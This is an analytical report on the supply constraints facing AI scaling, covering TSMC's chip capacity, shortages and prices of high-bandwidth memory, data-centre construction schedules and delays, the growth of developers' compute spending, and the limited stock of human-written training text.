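TSMC spent $29.8 billion on factories and equipment in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. For 2026 it first planned to spend $52–56 billion, then raised this to $60–64 billion in July. In October it raised its forecast of sales growth for the year to 44 per cent but left the spending plan unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Spending has stayed at roughly a third of sales, so TSMC has expanded only about as fast as its revenue. Each dollar also buys less capacity than before, because equipment prices have risen and capacity for 2-nanometre wafers costs substantially more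 to build than the same capacity for 3-nanometre ones.

One reason for the caution is that customers' forecasts add up to more than the whole market. Wei believes each customer is honest, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If three chip designers each plan to win half of the market, their orders come to 150 per cent of it, and at least one will not need all the wafers it asked for. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate, using information from the cloud companies that buy the finished chips.

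TSMC also checks that customers can use the chips it makes. In January the cloud companies assured Wei that they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that the bottleneck was TSMC's chips. They had a reason to say this, since they wanted him to build more. By October, TSMC was sending its own teams to American data centres to look at construction and power. The teams reported that the cloud companies were well prepared.

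The risks are also unevenly shared. On the figures above, an extra wafer brings in $20,000 for TSMC and $600,000 for the companies that sell the accelerators. But if demand doesn't appear, TSMC must pay for the idle factory. It would therefore build less than its customers want even if everyone agreed on the forecast. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about investing over $50 billion a year and that a careless decision would be a disaster for the company.

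So far, TSMC has underestimated demand. In January it expected sales to grow by close to 30 per cent in 2026, but it now forecasts 44 per cent. When an analyst suggested in July that demand for its most advanced chips was 30 to 50 per cent above supply, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave no number but called the gap very big. Overestimating demand would have been more expensive for TSMC, but not for its customers.

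TSMC is under growing pressure to expand. Analysts' forecasts of its spending in 2027 average $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. TSMC is considering sites in Texas. It is also discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory project started by Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, on condition that TSMC runs the plant. But customers keep raising their forecasts too. 郑 (2026) writes in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that Wei could not tell in October whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

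## Memory chips

TSMC's processor dies can't be used without memory chips beside them. Three companies make nearly all of these memory chips: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC keeps its prices down and makes customers wait, while the memory makers have let theirs rise sharply. Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 3.7 times its 2025 average, but output has grown only a little faster than before.

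### Stacking memory beside the processor

Phones, PCs and servers hold the data they are working on in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). In an ordinary server, the DRAM sits on separate modules, and its connection to the processor is far too narrow for an accelerator. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturers thin DRAM dies, stack them on a base die and run thousands of vertical wires through the stack. The stack goes right next to the processor during packaging.

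According to the investment bank William Blair, earlier generations of HBM have a connection 16 times as wide as an ordinary memory channel, and the newest, HBM4, doubles that width to 2,048 bits. At 11 billion bits a second on each line, one HBM4 stack delivers about 2.8 terabytes a second. In early 2026, Micron began volume shipments of a 12-layer HBM4 stack that holds 36 gigabytes, or 3 gigabytes per layer.

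A gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much of a wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to Micron. The vertical wires and the wide connection occupy space that could store data. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one bad layer or joint can ruin the stack. If each of 12 joints succeeded 99 per cent of the time, 11 per cent of stacks would fail. Micron expects the threefold ratio to rise. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* that Samsung likewise expects the next two generations to have larger dies and more wiring steps.

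In late 2025 HBM made up about 20 per cent of SK Hynix's DRAM shipments but an estimated half or more of its operating profit, according to Asia Business Daily. If HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, that 20 per cent would have used about 43 per cent of the company's DRAM wafers.

### Why long documents and agents depend on memory speed

To generate a token, an accelerator has to read the model's parameters from memory. Eight H100s, for example, have 640 gigabytes of memory between them and can read about 27 terabytes a second, so they can read a model with 65 billion one-byte parameters in 2.4 milliseconds. They can use a single reading to generate the next token for many users at once, so the reading time per user is small.

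The model also stores intermediate results, called the key-value cache, for every token in a user's text, and the chips have to read each user's cache separately. The table uses an assumed cache size of a third of a megabyte per token, which is typical for a model of this size.

| | 1,000-token conversations | 100,000-token documents |
|---|---|---|
| Cache per user | 0.33 GB | 33 GB |
| Users who fit in memory | About 1,750 | 17 |
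| Limit set by memory speed | 73,000 tokens/s | 730 tokens/s |
| Limit set by arithmetic | 61,000 tokens/s | 20,000 tokens/s |

With short conversations, the limits set by memory and arithmetic are close. With long documents, memory holds output to less than 4 per cent of what the processors could calculate, even after counting the extra arithmetic that long texts require. Real systems fall short of both limits, but the difference between short and long texts remains. Agents have the same problem because they accumulate files, error messages and their own reasoning as they work. But when a model first reads a document, the chips process many tokens in parallel, and arithmetic is usually the limit.

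When the cache outgrows HBM, operators move part of it to ordinary DRAM and to solid-state drives, which use NAND flash, another type of memory. The market research firm TrendForce reports that SK Hynix named this as a cause of rising demand for both DRAM and NAND. AI developers therefore compete with phone and PC makers for finished memory chips as well as for factory space.

### A price rise of 270 per cent

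박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* that Samsung's memory lines ran at 100 per cent of capacity from January to September 2026. Samsung's average memory price was about 270 per cent above the 2025 average. In the third quarter SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80 per cent. Even Micron's automotive and embedded division had a gross margin of 79 per cent in the quarter to May, up from 26 per cent a year earlier.

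Output has risen much less. S&P Global (2026) reports that SK Hynix expected industry-wide DRAM demand to grow by a percentage in the mid-20s in 2026, after growth in the high teens in 2025. Buyers take everything the factories make, so these figures are close to the growth in output.

Samsung's results give an estimate of the supply elasticity. Its memory revenue was 336.3 trillion won in nine months, or 448 trillion at an annual rate, which is 4.3 times the 104.1 trillion of 2025. The higher price accounts for a factor of 3.7, so the quantity sold rose by about 16 per cent. By the midpoint formula:

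elasticity = (0.16 ÷ 2.16) ÷ (2.70 ÷ 4.70) ≈ 0.13

Using the industry's growth of about 25 per cent instead gives an estimate of 0.19. Both figures are probably too high, because makers had planned much of this growth before prices rose sharply. Counting only growth above 2025's rate, which was in the high teens, gives about 0.05. Samsung's average price rose partly because it sold more HBM and other expensive products. Correcting for this would raise the estimate, but hardly enough to make supply look responsive.

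HBM is now a large part of an accelerator's cost. TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, a 36-gigabyte stack would cost about $860 to $1,580, and the eight stacks on an Nvidia Rubin accelerator would cost about $6,900 to $12,700. The processor dies would cost about $1,000 per accelerator, at $20,000 a wafer and 20 accelerators per wafer.

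TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, while total spending rises by half. That would leave about 9 per cent less for everything else in 2027, including processors and buildings. TSMC, however, expects accelerator revenue to grow by more than 50 per cent a year. The two forecasts are unlikely to both be right, so TrendForce's deserves some scepticism.

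### New factories

A memory factory takes at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, and it reaches full output well after it opens. SK Hynix had started its M15X factory in Cheongju by October 2025, ahead of schedule, and expects it to reach full capacity at the end of 2026. Its first factory in Yongin is due to start in 2027. MarketBeat (2025) reported that Micron had brought forward the first wafers from its new Idaho factory to mid-2027. If the Idaho factory increases production as quickly as M15X, it will reach full output in the second half of 2028.

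Memory makers used to get much of their growth from existing factories by shrinking circuits so that each wafer stored more. SK Hynix now gains less from each shrink, and HBM takes up more of its equipment. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that the company warned that more investment and factories will not necessarily increase supply. SK Hynix expects the DRAM demand that suppliers can meet to grow by a mid-20s percentage again in 2027.

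### Boom and glut

Buyers can often replace one company's ordinary DRAM with another's, so a small surplus can cause a price war. Valyu, a technology company, estimates that a leading memory factory costs roughly $14 billion or more. Once a maker has spent that money, it keeps producing as long as the price covers its running costs, even if it never recovers the investment. High prices have repeatedly led makers to build factories at the same time, which then opened as prices were falling.

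The German memory chip maker Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. Memory prices fell sharply again in 2019 after a two-year boom. In 2023, when demand for electronics had dropped after the pandemic, SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won. It now earns more than ten times that in a quarter, but the managers deciding whether to build new factories remember the loss.

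Only three large suppliers are left, so each also has to consider how its own expansion would affect the price. Suppose that 1 per cent more memory on the market lowers the price by 3 per cent. A maker with a third of the market that raises its output by 10 per cent adds 3.3 per cent to total supply and lowers the price by 10 per cent. Its revenue falls slightly, and it still has to pay for the factory. In earlier booms, makers often built anyway for fear of losing customers to a rival.

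Memory makers clearly have the money to expand faster. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders, roughly twice its capital spending for the year (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Much of the cash comes from a one-off gain on its stake in Kioxia, another memory maker, but the company could have put more of it into factories.

But the makers are expanding. In December 2025, Micron planned to invest about $20 billion in its 2026 financial year. By March it expected to spend over $25 billion, and at least $10 billion more than that the following year, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* that SK Hynix will build the shells of new factories early but open their clean rooms in stages and install machines only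 as demand requires. This is a sensible compromise because it shortens the next expansion without committing the company to all of the equipment.

TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* argues that the memory market has become less cyclical because most HBM is not a commodity. That is true while AI demand lasts, but if demand fell, HBM could make the next glut worse. Makers could switch production back to ordinary memory and get about three gigabytes of it for each gigabyte of HBM they gave up. On the 2025 figures, SK Hynix could ship 40 per cent more gigabytes this way without building new capacity.

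### Contracts and deposits

The makers want customers to bear more of this risk. SK Hynix has signed long-term contracts with 14 customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Prices can move within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits. Samsung has signed long-term contracts with ten customers, is negotiating with ten more and aims to have 60 to 70 per cent of its 2030 capacity under contract. It has already sold all of its HBM for 2027. Micron has committed over 75 per cent of its 2027 output, much of it under contracts that make customers pay whether or not they take the chips, according to *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026).

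SK Hynix also describes its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out until 2029, but it is counting sales it is still negotiating. Its customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply. Some of them may be sending the same request to all three makers, which would inflate demand in the way duplicate requests inflate the grid's connection queues.

These contracts should make new factories a safer investment, but five years is short. A factory ordered today might open in 2029, leaving only about two years of sales under a contract signed in 2026. Some customers have asked SK Hynix for longer terms, which would do more to encourage construction.

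### Taking memory from phones and using less of it

Memory makers are moving capacity from phones and PCs to servers. TrendForce expects PC makers to get less DRAM in 2027, and phone makers are already cutting production as memory costs rise, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). The research firm IDC forecast in June that PC prices would rise 17 per cent in 2026.

This cannot go on indefinitely. If AI started with 30 per cent of all DRAM, total output grew by 25 per cent a year and other buyers' supply stayed the same, AI's supply would grow by 83 per cent in the first year, 57 per cent in the second and 45 per cent in the third. The computing power of AI chip sales has grown 2.5-fold a year, so developers would have to use less memory per unit of computing unless phone and PC makers gave up much more.

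Some cloud companies have already replaced 96- and 128-gigabyte server modules with 32- and 64-gigabyte ones. Some accelerator designers are considering 8-layer HBM stacks instead of 12-layer ones. The same number of dies could then supply 50 per cent more accelerators with a full-width memory interface, though each would get a third less memory. Larger dies in the next generation should make up for much of the loss.

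Changes to model design can save even more memory. Many models now share one set of cached results among several of their internal components. The example above assumes that this sharing cuts the cache to an eighth of its size; without it, a single 100,000-token document would need about 260 gigabytes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek went further in 2024 with a compressed cache 93 per cent smaller than its previous model's. Developers can adopt such designs in their next model, much sooner than manufacturers can build a new factory, but they may use the savings to offer longer tasks instead of buying less memory.

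### When supply might catch up

Memory chip makers have repeatedly pushed back the date when they expect the shortage to end. In October 2025, SK Hynix expected HBM to remain tight even in 2027 (The Korea Times, 2025, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*). By July 2026, it predicted that 2027 would be the worst year and that the shortage would last until 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). It repeated the 2030 date in October.

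Micron has also extended its forecasts of the shortage. In December 2025 it expected memory to be short through and beyond 2026, and in June 2026 it expected tight supply beyond 2027, according to a transcript on Moomoo. By the end of September, it expected 2027 and 2028 to be much tighter than 2026 and could not say when the market would balance. Earlier industry forecasts were for balance in 2028. Samsung is slightly less pessimistic. In July it expected the shortage to last through 2028, according to *Samsung* (Chen, 2026), an article in the trade publication Digitimes. When it reported results in October, it still expected a tight market in 2028.

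So far the makers have erred by expecting relief too soon. But they benefit when customers fear a long shortage and sign contracts early. Investors are less convinced that the shortage will last. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak, and Wang (2026) described fears of oversupply in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to keep rising in 2027, but by no more than 5 per cent a quarter in the second half.

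Memory chips will very likely be in short supply through 2027, because the factories opening that year will not reach full output in time. Their output could ease the shortage noticeably from the second half of 2028. Whether it ends the shortage depends mostly on AI spending, which memory makers cannot predict much better than their customers can.

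## Building the data centre: which delays add up and which overlap

Accelerators and memory earn nothing until they are installed in a building with power and cooling. In *Counting Real AI Capacity*, Bajarin (2026) identifies fourteen conditions that a project must meet between ordering chips and selling computing time. A campus can have its chips, transformers and substation in place and still earn no revenue because the cooling loop has not passed its first test or the only crew that can certify the servers is busy elsewhere. How long a site takes depends on which steps must wait for others.

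### The critical path of a one-gigawatt site

The schedule below is illustrative, but its durations are realistic. It assumes that the site needs no new transmission line and that the developer orders the transformers on the first day. Slack is the number of months a step can slip without delaying the opening.

| Step | Months | Has to wait for | Earliest finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | 8 | Nothing | Month 8 | 9 |
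| Buildings | 14 | Permits | Month 22 | 9 |
| Cooling and wiring | 3 | Buildings | Month 25 | 9 |
| Grid studies and agreement | 18 | Nothing | Month 18 | 12 |
| Large transformers | 30 | Nothing | Month 30 | 0 |
| Substation | 4 | Agreement, transformers | Month 34 | 0 |
| Accelerators | 8 | Nothing | Month 8 | 26 |
| Installing and testing servers | 2 | Everything above | Month 36 | 0 |

The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Here it consists of the transformers (30 months), the substation (4 months) and the servers (2 months), for a total of 36 months. The chain that runs through the buildings takes only 27 months.

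If the builders finish in 7 months instead of 14, the site still opens in month 36, because it can't open until the substation is ready. Faster grid studies or chip deliveries save no time either. Getting the transformers six months sooner saves six months, but getting them a year sooner saves only nine months, because the buildings are then on the critical path.

A six-month delay to the permits doesn't delay the data centre's opening, but a six-month delay to the transformers delays it by six months. If both happen, the opening is still only six months late, because the delays overlap. But if the transformers are six months late and the server tests then take an extra month, the delays add up to seven months.

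Every sequence of construction steps ends with installing the servers, so installing them faster always brings the finish date forward. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks.

Cheap equipment can hold up a site. Transformers, circuit breakers and batteries make up less than a tenth of a data centre's cost, Futurism's *Cancel Culture* reports, but a site cannot open without them. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), found that suppliers were quoting delivery times of three to five years for one type of bushing, a small part inside large transformers. If a wait for bushings delayed the transformers until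 month 48, the site in the example would open in month 54.

Large cloud companies avoid such waits by reserving equipment before they finish designing a site. Some also buy from Chinese manufacturers, though few admit it. New factories will take longer to help. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028.

### Phases, tents and shared crews

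Gigawatt sites open one building at a time, so the first chips can earn money while construction continues. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene had the computing power of about 130,000 H100s in September 2025 and 510,000 in May 2026. Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, had no chips running in early September 2025. By late November 2026 it had the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

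Developers can also overlap steps that used to follow one another. In 2025, Meta put accelerators in weatherproof tents with prefabricated power and cooling while the concrete of the permanent buildings was still hardening. One of these sites went online faster than any other in SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a satellite study of 138 American projects due in 2025. The median project took five months less than SynMax's older data had suggested, and large sites were no slower than small ones.

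Speeding up the most visible step can save less time than expected, however. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to finish the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius in four months, using precast walls and prefabricated parts. The walls went up very quickly, but late deliveries added two months, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer than planned. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the 50 megawatts were complete in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months, which is still very fast for the industry.

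A shortage of electricians can stop independent steps from overlapping. Suppose the developer in the example replaces the grid connection with gas engines, which arrive in month 20 and take four months to install. With two crews of electricians, one can install the engines while the other wires the buildings, and the site opens in month 27. If one crew has to do both jobs, the site opens in month 29. Delays can also spread between sites, because a crew that finishes one project late starts the next one late. To attract workers, developers in Abilene pay high wages and provide housing on site. Prefabrication eases the shortage by moving some of the work to factories.

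### Did half of the planned capacity disappear?

In the spring of 2026, many news outlets reported that developers would delay or cancel half of the American data-centre capacity planned for that year. The figure came from the research company Sightline Climate. Earlier, in February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported Sightline's finding that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could face delays. Up to 11 gigawatts of capacity showed no sign of construction. Since construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, most of those sites could not have opened on time.

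By April, TechSpot was reporting that 30 to 50 per cent of American AI data centres due that year would be late or cancelled, and that only about 5 of at least 16 gigawatts were under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues give Sightline's US total as roughly 12 gigawatts, so the 16-gigawatt figure probably covers the whole world.

SemiAnalysis replied that Sightline had missed much of the real construction. In satellite images, the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts in the United States. It also argued that most of the missing projects had never been likely to open in 2026. One developer announced a 5-gigawatt campus, with 300 megawatts due to open that year, but satellite images show no construction and its website has little more than a contact button. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1 per cent for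 sites that the cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5 per cent for sites they rent.

SynMax's figures suggest that both sides are partly right. Developers originally said that nearly 600 American projects, totalling over 30 gigawatts, would open in 2026. By April, SynMax thought that only about 200 projects, totalling about 10 gigawatts, were likely to do so. About two thirds of the announced capacity would therefore not arrive on time, which is worse than the headlines claimed. But the United States added about 11 gigawatts in 2025, so adding 10 in 2026 would not be a collapse.

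They would not be growth either. The two companies disagree on this point, because SemiAnalysis expects deliveries to accelerate. Both sell forecasts, so they have a reason to present rivals' methods as naive. Knuhtsen and colleagues explain in more detail how they check individual sites, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients about some well-known delays before the companies involved announced them.

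Longer-range figures have the same weakness. According to Wood Mackenzie data in CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026), only a third of the 241 gigawatts that American developers had disclosed was under active development. In October, The Week's *Data centers* (2026) cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term, and reported that first-time developers make up almost half of the American pipeline. Announcements are therefore a poor basis for a forecast. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project serious once it has at least two of land, a power source and permits.

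Serious projects can be late too. Core Scientific, a former bitcoin-mining company, planned to start handing over sites to CoreWeave, including one in Denton, Texas, in the first half of 2025. Permits for an expansion, a redesign for new Nvidia servers and bad weather held up the work, and the company missed its revised end-of-year target.

### Local opposition and moratoria

Residents object to data centres' noise, water use, pollution and effect on electricity bills. In a Gallup poll from March 2026, cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, 71 per cent of American adults opposed building an AI data centre in their area. In a Pew survey that ended in August, 54 per cent considered data centres mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 per cent in January.

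By April, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed moratoria, which would stop new construction while officials study its effects. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that these have hardly affected supply. They name four Indiana counties that adopted moratoria, none of which had data centres. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 megawatts planned. Developers who expect to lose a vote often withdraw and apply somewhere else, and large companies keep several sites in reserve so they can do this.

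The argument was sound for 2026 but is weaker for later years. In July, New York's governor issued an executive order on very large data centres. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*, the state has not yet decided whether the order covers a 500-megawatt project near the land of the Tonawanda Seneca, who are fighting the project in court. In Finland, Google had to stop work on two data centres after local protests led to an environmental review. Epoch AI notes that Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a site under construction, has banned future data centres.

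How long a moratorium delays a site depends on the rest of the schedule. If it delays the permits in the grid-connected example by a year, the site opens only three months late, because the building schedule had nine months of slack. The version with gas engines has no such slack, so it opens a full year late, and both versions open in month 39. Developers who avoid the grid are therefore more exposed to delays from local opposition.

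Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico is running much more than a year late. The fuel cells that replaced its planned turbines still need gas, so delays to the gas pipeline delayed the whole project. In March 2026 the state's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April FERC's staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route, and in May FERC began a full review. Oracle had promised the campus for the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect its first power in 2029, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects a large amount of computing there by the end of 2028. Oracle has since declared force majeure, a legal step that protects it if events outside its control delay or end the project.

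### Edelman and Ho: why growth might slow

In September 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued that lead times would slow AI's growth even if money remained plentiful. Investors cannot be sure that a thousandfold increase in computing would pay off, so they would rather fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns and then decide on the next. But each increase takes longer to build than the last because it adds a slower step.

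| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent accelerators | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy accelerators | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

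As spending rises from $30 million to $300 billion, an increase of four tenfold steps, the lead time grows from nothing to between four and five years. Edelman and Ho therefore estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year.

Edelman and Ho apply this to OpenAI, which they estimated had more than $15 billion worth of compute. Its annual spending had grown 2.2-fold in a year, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times they expect it around 2035.

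The size of this delay is less certain than the argument behind it. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would move the date only to about 2032. Edelman and Ho let the delays accumulate, so if the first increase takes one extra year and the second takes two, the date moves to about 2033 or 2034, closer to their forecast. They acknowledge that the effect could be half their estimate. xAI built its first Memphis cluster in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money.

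### What has happened since

Growth has sped up instead. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026) that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If OpenAI's spending keeps tripling each year, it would reach $1 trillion in mid-2029, sooner than Edelman and Ho expected even without delays.

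Individual sites have grown quickly too. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year. This estimate rests on only ten successive records, several set by the same sites, and errors in the data mean the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Edelman and Ho had expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, Epoch AI expected it to be the world's largest by January 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents.

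However, in the same projections, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Between July 2026 and January 2028, the projected record grows only about 2.2-fold a year. Edelman and Ho predicted a slowdown of this kind, but it could also be chance because the sample is so small.

One of the two main causes of the developers' faster growth is that they have taken a larger share of the world's computing power. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Memphis data centre and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year. Edelman and Ho had assumed that renting worked only up to about $30 million. Anthropic didn't have to wait for construction because xAI had already built the capacity.

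OpenAI and Anthropic cannot keep expanding their compute faster than the world's total for long. Epoch AI estimated that together they used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. If the world's compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, as it did recently, they would reach that share in just over three years. After that they could grow only as fast as the world's supply, which depends on chip factories and power plants that take years to build.

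The other cause is that investors have seen results quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the next three months. Epoch AI found that much of the borrowing for Anthropic's data centres came before that jump. Investors now pay for the next expansion before the previous one is finished, so the lead times overlap instead of adding up.

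The evidence therefore counts against Edelman and Ho's view of investors, but it suggests that long lead times will still have an effect, only later. Their date of 2035 looks too late. The whole industry's annual spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion. Even if spending levelled off there, a developer that used a third of the new capacity would have $1 trillion worth after about three years, ignoring the ageing of the chips. A slowdown is more plausible around 2029, when the leading developers run out of other companies' computing power to take over.

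## Text written by people: the web, licences and copyright

Spending more money can eventually add power plants and chip factories, but it has much less effect on how much people write. People write mainly for readers, employers and friends, and AI developers pay for a tiny part of what they write. Most of what a developer can buy is access to existing text.

### How fast people write

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that people put between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text online in 2024, most of it on social media and other platforms. The number of internet users grows by only 2 to 4 per cent a year, and each user writes about as much as before. Old pages also disappear, with 2 to 16 per cent of links breaking each year. The paper therefore projects that text on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, will grow by 0 to 10 per cent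 a year. At 5 per cent, it would double in 14 years.

Common Crawl's page counts make this growth look faster than it is, because its crawler often returns to the same pages. The non-profit's archive supplies most public training sets. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it holds over 300 billion web pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, which works out at 12 to 20 per cent a year. Villalobos and colleagues counted only 75 billion distinct addresses in the archive when it held 250 billion pages.

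Payments from AI developers are too small to change how much people write. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI, one of the largest of its kind, was worth more than $250 million over five years, according to press reports. That added roughly half a per cent to News Corp's annual revenue of about $10 billion.

Hiring people to write training text would take an enormous workforce. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. AI companies now spend on that scale, but the calculation assumes that people compose text as fast as a typist copies a page. If each person instead wrote 1,000 finished words on 250 days a year, the same workforce would produce 2.5 trillion words, or about 3 trillion tokens, at 12 cents a word if wages totalled $300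 billion.

### The 2024 forecast

To estimate the stock of text, Villalobos and colleagues first measured the size of Google's index. They searched for 100 words whose frequency in web text they knew, and inferred from the number of results that the index held about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of text and a token takes about 4 bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they put the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

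Much of this is spam, duplicates or boilerplate. Epoch AI concluded from experiments with filtered web text that developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of the total. It then multiplied the usable amount by up to five, because models can learn from the same text more than once. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If 20 per cent of the web is usable, there are only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text to train on.

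Their forecast of demand combines two methods. One extends the historical growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other starts from the compute available for a training run and the finding that a model learns most efficiently from about 20 tokens per parameter:

training tokens = √(20 × FLOP ÷ 6)

For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, this gives about 18 trillion tokens. Because the amount of text grows with the square root of compute, four times as much compute calls for only twice as much text. A run that could use 300 trillion tokens efficiently would need about 270 times as much compute.

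Together, the two methods imply that developers will use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than the formula gives, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Training this way would bring the date forward by about a year.

Fortune (2024) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers, compared the use of human-written text to a gold rush that depletes a natural resource. Unlike gold, text remains available after use, so a developer who ran out of new text would lose only the option of improving models by adding more.

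### How large training sets have become

The table combines Epoch AI's list of training sets with newer reports.

| Model | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
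| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |

The GLM-5 figure comes from Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* and the last figure from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's, they would have reached 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, the size of Qwen3's, and 86 trillion a year later. None of the 2026 models in the table was trained on close to that many tokens.

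Individual developers are still expanding their training sets. DeepSeek's grew from 15 to 33 trillion tokens in about a year and a half, or roughly 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach the 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text in 2028 and the effective stock of 300 trillion in about 2030. The forecast's range therefore still looks reasonable, although its central date of 2028 seems a little early.

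The evidence has large gaps. Leading American developers rarely publish the size of their training sets, and some Chinese developers have stopped doing so. Moonshot did not disclose how many tokens it used for Kimi K3, a model with 2.78 trillion parameters, according to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. The published totals can also include text written by AI, so developers may have used less human text than the table suggests. Slower growth does not prove that text is scarce, because developers may gain more from better text or later stages of training than from more text.

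The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, and says models are approaching this limit. DeepSeek's training set is already three times that size, so the estimate can only be right if "high-quality" means something much narrower than "worth training on".

### Which text a developer can get quickly

Most of the sizes below come from Villalobos and colleagues or follow from their figures. The times are rough judgements.

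| Source | Approximate tokens | Time to obtain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web, from existing crawls | 130 trillion before filtering | Days to weeks | Filtering, legal risk |
| Openly licensed text | 2 trillion | Days | Small size |
| Scanned books | Up to 18 trillion | Months to years | Scanning, copyright |
| A large publisher's archive | 10 billion | Months | Negotiation |
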